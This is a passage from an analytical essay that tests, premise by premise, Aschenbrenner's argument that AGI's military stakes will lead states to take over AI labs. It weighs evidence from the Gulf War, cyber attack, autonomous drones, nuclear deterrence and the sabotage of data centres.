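# Will AGI's military stakes lead states to take over its developers? Testing the argument premise by premise

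## What the argument claims, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have used the term loosely, so *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a concrete definition: an AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten broad mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier developers, or labs for short, are the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file and has enough chips can run the model.

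Some writers predict that governments will take control of AGI's development because of its military importance. Leopold Aschenbrenner stated this prediction most fully in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, OpenAI fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the series. He therefore has a financial stake in AGI, though that doesn't settle whether his argument is right.

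### The five premises

Aschenbrenner does not number his steps. In order, they come to this:

1. Military advantage: whoever leads in superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, nuclear-armed rivals included, at acceptable cost.
2. Recognition: the national security establishment (the armed forces, intelligence agencies and officials responsible for a state's defence) comes to believe this and acts on the belief.
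3. Security: private firms cannot keep the weights, or the methods behind them, from a determined foreign state.
4. Authority: private executives have no rightful claim to command a power of that size.
5. Control: a state that accepts all this will take over development, because nothing less will do.

The case for military advantage rests on speed. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two would matter as much as the American-led coalition's technological edge did in the Gulf War. In the chapter on military power in *Situational Awareness*, he argues that such a lead would threaten even nuclear deterrents. Better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming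 missile. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow this progress, but thinks the advantage would not require godlike advances.

Aschenbrenner expects governments to recognize the stakes late and suddenly. His model is early 2020, when the United States went within weeks from ignoring covid to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars. He also cites the atomic bomb, which officials were slow to pursue at first. He expects the turning point for AI to be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the labs.

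Aschenbrenner argues for the security premise in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*. A rival could get the product of trillions in investment by copying one file, the model's weights, or could train an equivalent model after stealing the "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished technical breakthroughs. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its first priority, and that only "more or less, a government project" would reduce the odds to single digits.

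He argues by analogy that a chief executive should not have authority over superintelligence. Nobody would let one hold a private nuclear arsenal, and superintelligence would be at least as powerful. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long checked the power of the American state, whereas the labs' special governance arrangements, he writes, failed their first test.

The security and authority premises do not depend on each other. Aschenbrenner holds that security alone is, in some sense, enough to require a government project, so a reader who rejects the point about authority still has to answer the one about theft. The military argument fails, however, if the premise about military advantage, the premise about recognition or the final step is wrong. He gives two supplementary reasons for the state to step in: someone has to be able to slow the race when safety tests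 look bad, and someone has to lead an alliance of democracies against authoritarian rivals.

The final step gets the least argument. In the security chapter, Aschenbrenner first writes that adequate protection will be possible only with government help, but by the end of the same paragraph he describes that help as something like a government project. The two differ because an intelligence agency can vet staff, test defences and guard buildings for a company that still decides for itself what to train.

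### Three readings of "must"

"The state must take control" can be a forecast (it will happen), a claim of necessity (nothing else will keep the weights safe or preserve the lead) or a recommendation (it should happen). The forecast is wrong if superintelligence arrives and the labs still run themselves. The claim of necessity is wrong if a lighter arrangement is enough. The recommendation can be wrong even if the forecast comes true, because the government may run the labs badly.

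Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Yet much of the chapter argues from need. One of its headings is "Why The Project is the only way", and he calls the government project the only plausible response and the only sane option. To get from need to a forecast, he must also assume that governments do what they need to do, yet he expects Washington to be late and ham-fisted, and he is not confident that its project would be competent. He could reply that a clumsy state can still act once it is frightened enough, but the forecast would then rest mainly on fear and much less on the long list of things the country "will need".

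If the argument is read as a forecast, its security and authority premises also have to describe what officials believe about the labs, because governments act on those beliefs. A lab with excellent security could lose its independence if officials distrust it, while a lab with poor security could stay independent if officials don't notice the problem. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he says that a libertarian may disagree with him about private arsenals, but that he is sure people in Washington will agree with him.

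It is no surprise that readers run the three together. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, takes the essay as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, which is a recommendation. Other writers commit themselves to one reading:

- Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes the pure recommendation, on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.
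- Adam Thierer makes the opposite one in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- The chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, has offered a conditional forecast. In his remarks in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, nationalisation follows if Silicon Valley both takes white-collar jobs and refuses the military.

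AI 2040's *Plan A* comes from forecasters who avoid confusing what they predict with what they want by writing a separate document for each.

One can accept most of the premises and still reject the recommendation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains strategic importance, and they treat a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures. They think such a project would carry a high risk of war, permanent authoritarian rule and humans losing control of AI, so they favor an international halt to frontier development instead. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Aschenbrenner thinks, states could also respond by banning it.

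*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection. It argues that the forecast is "performative" rather than descriptive, because presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. This matters for testing the argument because if the essay persuades officials to launch a project, the forecast will come true even if the premise about military advantage is false.

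### What counts as takeover

Aschenbrenner leaves the form of state control very open. He says it might be "literal nationalization" but need not be. The labs might have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, they might form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, or Western labs might "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" agree to merge. He says in a footnote that his main version would involve more privatisation than there has ever been for anything in the class of weapons of mass destruction, since private firms that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one. He also uses phrases such as "in some form" and "one way or another" when he discusses these options.

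The forecast of "some form of government AGI project" is so vague that almost any future would fit it. Boeing runs itself, chooses its own civilian products and sells to whomever it likes, except for military goods such as stealth fighters. If a lab with large defence contracts counts as a government AGI project, then ordinary military procurement could be almost enough to fulfil the forecast. He compares the "voluntary" merger to the commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes another voluntary accord that the labs signed there in September 2026, this time to "self-police". The forecast's wording doesn't settle whether that accord counts as a first step towards a government project or only as a press event.

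Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading labs will merge, Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. These predictions are bold and specific enough for anyone to check, but only the looser version of the argument looks inevitable. A commenter under *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* regards military and intelligence involvement as inevitable and already happening, but considers nationalisation followed by something like the Manhattan Project only "fairly plausible".

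The word "nationalisation" does little to distinguish state takeover from weaker forms of control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) applies it to government ownership stakes in companies, which may give the state no say over research, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that it can obscure as much as it clarifies. A better test is who directs the work. From here on, "state takeover" means that the state directs who develops AGI, how and for what, whether through ownership, forced merger or a project under its command. "Control short of takeover" means that the state has binding power over a developer's products, customers or security, but development stays in private hands.

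| Arrangement | Who decides what gets developed | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The military buys access to a finished model | The firm | Neither |
| The government holds shares but gives no orders | The firm | Neither |
| The law requires security vetting of staff and data centres | The firm, under conditions | Control short of takeover |
| Officials can block a training run or a release | The firm, subject to a veto | Control short of takeover |
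| Labs merge into a venture whose programme the state sets | The state | Takeover |
| The state employs the researchers itself | The state | Takeover |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in November 2026 that the government have the authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan. This is the veto in the fourth row. Whether the Boeing model counts as takeover depends on what the state controls. A lab that only sells to the Pentagon is still private for the purposes of this argument, but if the state also decides which firms may build AGI and for what purpose, it has taken over, whoever owns the shares.

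### AGI or superintelligence

The argument's premises are mostly about superintelligence, the stage that would bring the decisive military advantage, though people usually discuss it as an argument about AGI. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner likens AGI to the atomic bomb, which did the work of a large conventional air raid more efficiently, and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which could annihilate a country. He writes that human-level AI would be highly consequential, but in some sense only "a more efficient version of what we already know".

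In his argument, the automation of AI research leads from the first stage to the second. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips at about a dollar an hour each. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that matches the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab. He supposes that this increase in effort speeds up progress only tenfold. Ten years of improvement in algorithms would then take one year, a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more computing power.

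Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck, because the 100 million researchers would have no more of it than human researchers would. His friend James Bradbury asks why, if extra research effort speeds things up so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the frontier. Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the most compelling form of the counterargument, but he still expects the passage from AGI to superintelligence to take about a year, or a few years at most. Meta's AI chief sounded as confident in November 2026, writing that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams reports in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, though this announcement is not evidence about how long the step takes.

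If this step fails and AGI arrives without superintelligence, the premise about military advantage loses the support that Aschenbrenner gives it. An army with AGI would gain a great deal from a vast supply of cheap analysts, programmers and planners, but he offers no argument that it could disarm a nuclear power. Theft of the weights would still do harm, although the thief would gain a workforce rather than a short cut to superintelligence. The head of a lab would be more like the head of a big contractor than the owner of a private arsenal. A slow government would have more time to recognise the stakes, which might make recognition easier, but the stakes would be lower. The final step would be weakened most, because Aschenbrenner himself grants that regulation may be appropriate in worlds where AI develops more slowly. There would still be a decent case for state control short of takeover,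 but the case for takeover itself would be poor.

### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that AGI would bring military advantage would be an AI-driven advance that threatens a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Gains that stall in testing and manufacture, or that rivals copy within months, would be evidence against it. High scores on mathematics or coding tests are weak evidence either way, because a lead in AI must still be converted into a military lead, which Barnett and Scher list as a separate hurdle for any American project. Showing that armies will depend on AI is not enough either. Armies also depend on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, and *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that the government has remained only a customer for all of these. The argument has to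 show, rather than assume, that AGI is comparable to nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will prove "more like nukes than the internet", while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

A government's recognition of AGI's military stakes has to show in what it does: spending money, assigning people and issuing legal orders in ways it would not unless it believed AGI could decide wars. Speeches are weak evidence, especially in the United States, where the official vocabulary has become misleading. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which Nordangård quotes in *Donald Trump and World Economic Forum are externalizing the Superintelligence*, directed the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The Justice Department's new Super Intelligence task force, which Novak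 covers in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, is meant to protect American AI from compromise and from misuse by foreign actors and fraudsters. Its name does not mean that anyone in the department expects machines smarter than people.

A theft of weights from a private lab would support the security premise only if a state project would have kept them safer, which is open to doubt. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing supply chains could bring Chinese sabotage tools into its own data centres. If a private lab held out against the most capable attackers, with or without official help, that would count against the premise. An absence of reported thefts would not, since skilled spies conceal their thefts.

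The authority premise is partly a value judgment, which evidence can't settle. The factual question is whether the head of a lab could use such a system against the state's wishes, or whether existing law would prevent it. The forecast also depends on what officials will tolerate. In early 2026, the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military use of its AI. The Cairo Review credits the dispute with bringing the question of private control into public view. The dispute is evidence that officials will contest a firm's terms, but it doesn't show that they want to run the firm's research.

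The last premise can be tested by looking at what a state does after it tries lighter controls. If officials can veto releases, vet staff and guard the weights, and are content with that, the premise is false even if the other four are true. If they find these powers too slow or too weak and move on to directing the research, the premise gains considerable support. The United States has barely begun to try such controls. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, in September 2026, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

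## Testing whether AGI would be militarily decisive

The premise about military advantage is a strong claim because it covers rivals with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear it and could do as it liked with its rivals. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a strategic monopoly.

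AI might produce such an advantage through faster weapons research, cyber attacks, autonomous forces, or the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The first three might be enough to beat a country without nuclear weapons, but against Russia or China they would be decisive only if they also helped to neutralise the enemy's nuclear forces.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of the policy research organisation RAND, gave a US Senate subcommittee a more cautious version of the claim. He said AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", shift the sources of national power, help non-experts build dangerous weapons, act as an independent agent, or set off a destabilising race. Only the wonder weapon resembles Aschenbrenner's premise. The other four problems would give a government good reasons to worry about AGI even if nobody could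 win a war with it.

### From a design to a weapon in service

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In *Situational Awareness*, he uses the war to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. He adds that if AI improves fast enough, a lead of only a few months in superintelligence might be just as decisive.

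The size of the lead depends on how long one side has superintelligence to itself and how much faster its research runs. Six months of research at ten times the normal speed yields five years of progress.

| Time before a rival catches up | Progress at ten times normal speed | Speed-up needed for a 20 to 30 year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5 years | 40 to 60 times |
| One year | 10 years | 20 to 30 times |
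| Two years | 20 years | 10 to 15 times |
| Three years | 30 years | About 7 to 10 times |

Aschenbrenner envisions a century of military progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of somewhat more than tenfold. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would reproduce the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, but a lead of six months would fall far short. His argument that a lead of only months could be decisive rests instead on hacking that shuts down whole armies, swarms of small drones that threaten enemy leaders, and engineered bioweapons.

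The tenfold figure is an assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues also use it, supposing that 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human pace would speed up AI development only tenfold. But their guess is about AI research, most of which happens on computers. Weapons research also needs test ranges, materials and factories, so we can't assume the same speedup there.

A research lead is also temporary. Suppose the rival reaches the same tenfold speed six months after the leader. It starts five years of progress behind, but makes that progress in the next six months. The leader therefore has the design for any given weapon about six months before the rival does. If the weapon takes each side two years to manufacture, the leader will have it two years after completing the design, and the rival will have it about six months later.

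After an AI designs a weapon, much of the work is still physical. For a new missile, engineers build prototypes, fire them and fix what breaks. Suppliers qualify the parts. Someone has to equip a factory, build a stockpile, train crews and work out how to use the missile in war. Suppose a weapon normally takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of physical work. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the total drops to 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.6. Even if the thinking took no time, six years would remain. These proportions are illustrative, and simulation would save some of the physical testing, but a tenfold gain overall requires the physical work to speed up about tenfold too, which Aschenbrenner counts on robots to achieve.

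Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps' university press, skips this stage. He asks what would happen if an AI wrote a million doctoral dissertations in a week, then in a day, then in an hour, and calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon. But writing dissertations, however quickly, does not produce tested missiles. His comparison of AGI with thermonuclear weapons comes from Aschenbrenner, so it adds no independent support.

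Pimpale (2026) makes a better argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, because he looks at what military hardware costs and why. He expects AI to make this hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. His evidence includes the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on production. If AI eliminated every cost except production, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

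Pimpale thinks they could drop a long way. A star tracker, the device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, spread over few units. The argument is fair for research but weaker for testing, since somebody still has to shake, heat and irradiate the device.

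Mitre told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it first. The best reply to this objection is that earlier inventions could not help anyone adopt them, whereas a superintelligence could write the training manuals, plan the logistics and redesign the units. Pimpale adds that contractors pay a premium for engineers with security clearances, while the government would have to clear an AI only once before running any number of copies. These advantages would speed up planning and paperwork but do little for manufacturing and testing, which are likely to take up most of a short lead.

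### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that technology alone did not produce the result of the 1991 Gulf War. He counts 240 attackers lost out of 795,000, fewer than one in 3,000 and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War, also a rout. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, stood and fought, which is evidence against the usual story that air power had broken the Iraqi army before the ground war began.

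The low losses are hard to attribute to better tanks, because coalition troops with older tanks did not suffer more. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without heat-sensing sights or modern armour, and lost fewer of them than the Army did of its advanced M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s regularly fought mock battles against a practice enemy that simulated Iraq's best Soviet-made tanks, and the American units almost always lost.

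Biddle argues that modern weapons made Iraqi mistakes far deadlier than older weapons would have. The Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away across the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi artillery gave almost no support. Forward observers sent no warning, so many crews mistook the opening shots for another air raid and left their tanks for the shelters.

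He tested this with a computer model of one battle, 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops had destroyed a Guard brigade. Analysts reran the simulated battle with different equipment and mistakes.

| Change to the American side | Iraqi mistakes | Simulated US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| None | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| None | No warning only | 5 |
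| None | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

With both mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite their technology. This counts against Aschenbrenner's argument, because a rival with much worse AI could still correct both mistakes with a shovel and a radio.

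But the simulation also partly supports him. Correcting only one of the mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis, and Biddle concludes that the better the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defence has to be. If that trend continued, a superintelligent attacker might destroy an army by exploiting mistakes that no human officer would notice. The corrected case also assumes a level of skill that few armies have. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, explains that the model gives the Iraqis American levels of skill in everything except the mistakes that the analysts put in.

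Daryl Press disagreed with Biddle, arguing that the coalition's technology and its skill were each enough to produce the rout without the other. Biddle replies that this explains why the coalition won easily, but not why it lost so few people. He also notes that Iraqi gunners, though poor shots, destroyed four of the supposedly near-invulnerable M1A1 tanks in a single battle. Biddle probably has the stronger argument, but Aschenbrenner's case doesn't depend on record-low losses. Israel's victory in 1967 was decisive at more than ten times the coalition's loss rate. Aschenbrenner can't, however, infer the outcome of a war from the number of years between the two sides' equipment. And since Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the Gulf War is evidence only about subnuclear dominance.

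### Cyber attack

Cyber attack is the route that needs the least manufacturing, so a lead of a few months could matter most there. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a lab announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to launch a cyber attack in return. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-enabled weapon that suddenly destroys all of a state's critical infrastructure, but they class it as subnuclear because a country with no electricity could still have working missiles.

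Besides writing the code, the attackers have to get into each network, stay there unnoticed, and learn how it is set up, which may include equipment with no outside connection. The attacks all have to take effect at the same time, and a military force has to be ready to act in the hours or days before the defenders recover.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who has written about nuclear deterrence and AI for *Foreign Affairs*, told 80,000 Hours that cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a nuclear command system and the hardest to assess. He said an attacker can't test its malware on the real command network, because the attempt could look like the start of a nuclear war. It has to use a model of the network, which will be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the real one. Keeping long-term access to the network is also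 risky, since the defender may find the intruder and retaliate.

Some of the capability already exists. Pimpale points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a nuclear early-warning system outright, but he expects such tools to confuse or delay it, or to make its operators trust it less. His doubt about outright hacking carries some weight because he is arguing that deterrence is in danger.

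High scores on hacking tests are good evidence that a model can find a way into a system, but weak evidence that it would give a state a decisive military advantage. Testers can give a model many attempts at a practice network they know completely, whereas a state attacking its enemy's command system gets one attempt at a network it has never fully seen. Stronger evidence would be a model disabling several large, unfamiliar and well-defended networks at once, then keeping them down while expert teams with their own AI tried to restore them. Even then, the damage would have to last long enough for other forces to exploit it.

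### Autonomous forces

Aschenbrenner expects robot armies, and billions of drones made in factories that build more factories. Hendrycks and colleagues class one part of this, designing a military drone, as a "tame" problem, with clear limits and a clear test of success. They class securing the supply chain, reorganising the armed forces around AI and keeping meaningful human control over command as "wicked" problems, which can't be solved once and for all.

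The drones need motors, batteries, chips and explosives in huge numbers. The army has to test them against jamming and decoys, carry them to the front and repair them. A short head start gives an overwhelming numerical advantage only if production grows fast enough. Aschenbrenner thinks the whole economy could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year. If drone output grows by 50 percent a year in both countries and one starts two years earlier, the leader makes 2.25 times as many drones as its rival. That is a serious advantage, but armies have lost wars with larger ones. If output doubles every six months, the same two years give the leader 16 times as many. Building billions of drones within a short lead would require something like the faster rate, and therefore factories that largely build themselves.

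Biddle's findings suggest that skill is a stronger argument for autonomous forces than numbers. He found that technology gives an advantage when skilled troops use it against unskilled ones, and armies take years to build skill. A state with software that fights well could install it in every machine at once, so it might gain a well-trained army as fast as it could build the hardware. Its rival would need AI good enough to avoid the obvious mistakes, which is easier than matching the leader, but a backward army might still fail to do it.

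Nuclear weapons would still matter. A robot army at the border of a nuclear power would give that country's leaders more reason to threaten a nuclear strike, as long as they could still carry one out.

### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

A state has a second-strike capability only if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could defeat such a force by destroying every weapon at once, by cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or by shooting down whatever the victim launches.

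Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, and they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. AI might help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But defenders can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

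An attacker also has to find every submarine. Suppose the enemy has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, at least one boat escapes, and one boat may carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99 percent sure of finding the whole fleet, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance of finding each boat. The attacker also has to sink the boats it finds. If it has a 95 percent chance of finding each boat and a 95 percent chance of sinking each one it finds, the chance of destroying all ten is about 36 percent.

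The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the chances of finding each submarine are independent. If the attacker finds the submarines by breaking into the system their navy uses to communicate with them, it may find either all of them or none, and the chance of complete success could be close to 95 percent. A superintelligence would be most dangerous if it discovered a single method that exposed the whole fleet. But a single countermeasure could also hide the whole fleet again, and the attacker might not learn of it until it was too late.

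AI would help more in finding truck-mounted missiles, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can look through. But Lalwani notes that defenders can hang netting over roads, build decoys and move the trucks at night or under cloud, none of which requires good AI. She also asks whether a president would trust a system that pinpointed all of China's nuclear weapons with supposed certainty. Nobody can rehearse the attack, and if the system were wrong, the United States could lose several cities.

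Missile defence could stop a few surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner's example is Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of some 300 missiles. That rate is not enough against nuclear weapons, because ten of every 1,000 incoming warheads would get through. Winter-Levy says an American shield against North Korea's small arsenal could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoys also usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

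Pimpale answers that these are all problems of cost, and that AI will change the costs. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so an attacker can always add missiles for less than it costs to stop them. He then supposes that interceptors fall to $100,000 while missiles stay at $1 million, which makes defense cheaper than attack. But this requires a hundredfold fall in price, and he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring an interceptor to $1 million, the same as a missile, before counting decoys or interceptors that miss.

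His full plan for a disarming strike is the most detailed case that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The attacker builds a large network of radar satellites, adds satellites that use lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and sends underwater drones to follow the submarines they find. It also puts tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. Missiles on low, fast trajectories cut the warning to as little as ten minutes over 2,000 kilometres. Very accurate, low-yield warheads might keep deaths to tens of thousands, which he thinks would weaken the taboo against nuclear war. Parts of this are under way, and he expects the first American satellite for the radar network in 2028.

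No step in the plan is physically absurd, but together the steps form an enormous construction programme, most of it in orbit where rivals can watch. The leader would have to stay ahead for years while building it. Pimpale's scenario therefore concerns a long lead and gives little support to Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months. A threatened state could meanwhile build more silos and submarines, though Pimpale warns that each one might cost more than the attacker would spend to defeat it.

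An attacker also has to defeat the arrangements nuclear states have made in case their defences and command systems fail. Some of their bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain orders to retaliate if the country no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger a response if an attack destroyed its leadership. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that would pass under any missile shield.

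The best objection to Winter-Levy and Lalwani is that their argument depends on defenders having time to respond, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast jump in AI could change the conclusion. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would invent something outside all the present categories. Still, several of the defences are already in place, and the decoys and netting are quick to make. Edward Geist thinks AI may even strengthen deterrence. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he expects AI to be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception, and calls it a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the phrase for their list of superweapons that might undermine deterrence. Which of them is right depends on whether AI helps the hiding side or the searching side more, and no public evidence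 settles that yet.

Even an imperfect ability to disarm a rival might help a state coerce it. A state that thought it had an 80 percent chance of destroying the other side's weapons might push harder in a crisis. Winter-Levy replies that resolve matters more than strength in a contest between nuclear powers. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on any issue over which Russia would risk nuclear war. So an advantage short of near-certainty probably wouldn't let a state override a rival's core interests.

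On present evidence, only superintelligence might let a state disarm a nuclear power. To do so, the state would have to keep its lead long enough to build something like Pimpale's system, or AI would have to find a shortcut that nobody can yet describe. The race to AGI also looks less attractive when rivals have nuclear weapons. LawAI's commentary points out that the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins.

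### Whether rivals would wait

A decisive advantage takes time to build, and other states may intervene before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to a strategic monopoly should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Spies would identify the training run, and insiders or hackers would then corrupt the data or quietly degrade the model. If that failed, a rival could attack the cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think burying the data centres would be a poor defence because construction could take three to five times as long as usual and would cost several hundred billion dollars.

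If they are right, superintelligence could be decisive in principle and still never give any state a decisive advantage. A secret government project in the desert would be no safer from sabotage, because satellites would see it. But the rival has to know which training run matters and act before it ends. Pimpale says that sabotage works only if it comes early, and that a direct attack on data centres would probably start a war. The state that owns the data centres may also have nuclear weapons, in which case the saboteur has to consider retaliation.

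Quiet sabotage is therefore more credible than open attack but less certain to stop the project. Mitre adds that states will act on what they believe AGI can do as well as what it can really do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was months from a wonder weapon could still decide to strike first.

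## Telling a military stake from an economic one

AGI could make a state more powerful in two ways. It could serve as a weapon, for example by breaking into enemy networks. Or it could spread through the economy and make nearly everything more productive, which would give the state more money, better factories and more skilled people to draw on in a war. A state would need a different kind of control over AGI for each.

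A weapon gives the greatest advantage when only one side has it, so a government has good reason to keep it secret and to be its only user. People use a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across the whole economy and keep improving it for decades. Most of its benefits come from firms that find uses its inventors never thought of, which they can't do if a government keeps the technology to itself.

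The economic cost of secrecy depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that an economy would grow by 5 percent a year if every firm could use AGI, and by 2 percent if secrecy limited it to the government. With access for every firm, the economy would be about 6 percent larger after two years and a third larger after ten than it would be under secrecy. A government that expects to win a race within two years might therefore accept secrecy, while one that expects decades of rivalry would lose a great deal of output by it.

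### What makes a technology strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for deciding which technologies need attention from the top of government. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe were both at the University of Oxford when they wrote it. They multiply three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

- Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness.
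- An externality is a benefit or harm to the country that the firm or branch of the armed forces making the decision doesn't take into account. It may therefore invest too little, or take too much risk.
- Nationalization here has nothing to do with state ownership. It means the degree to which the benefit or harm falls on one nation and not equally on its rivals.

Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they need no special attention. Basic science is important, and firms invest too little in it, but rivals can also read the published papers.

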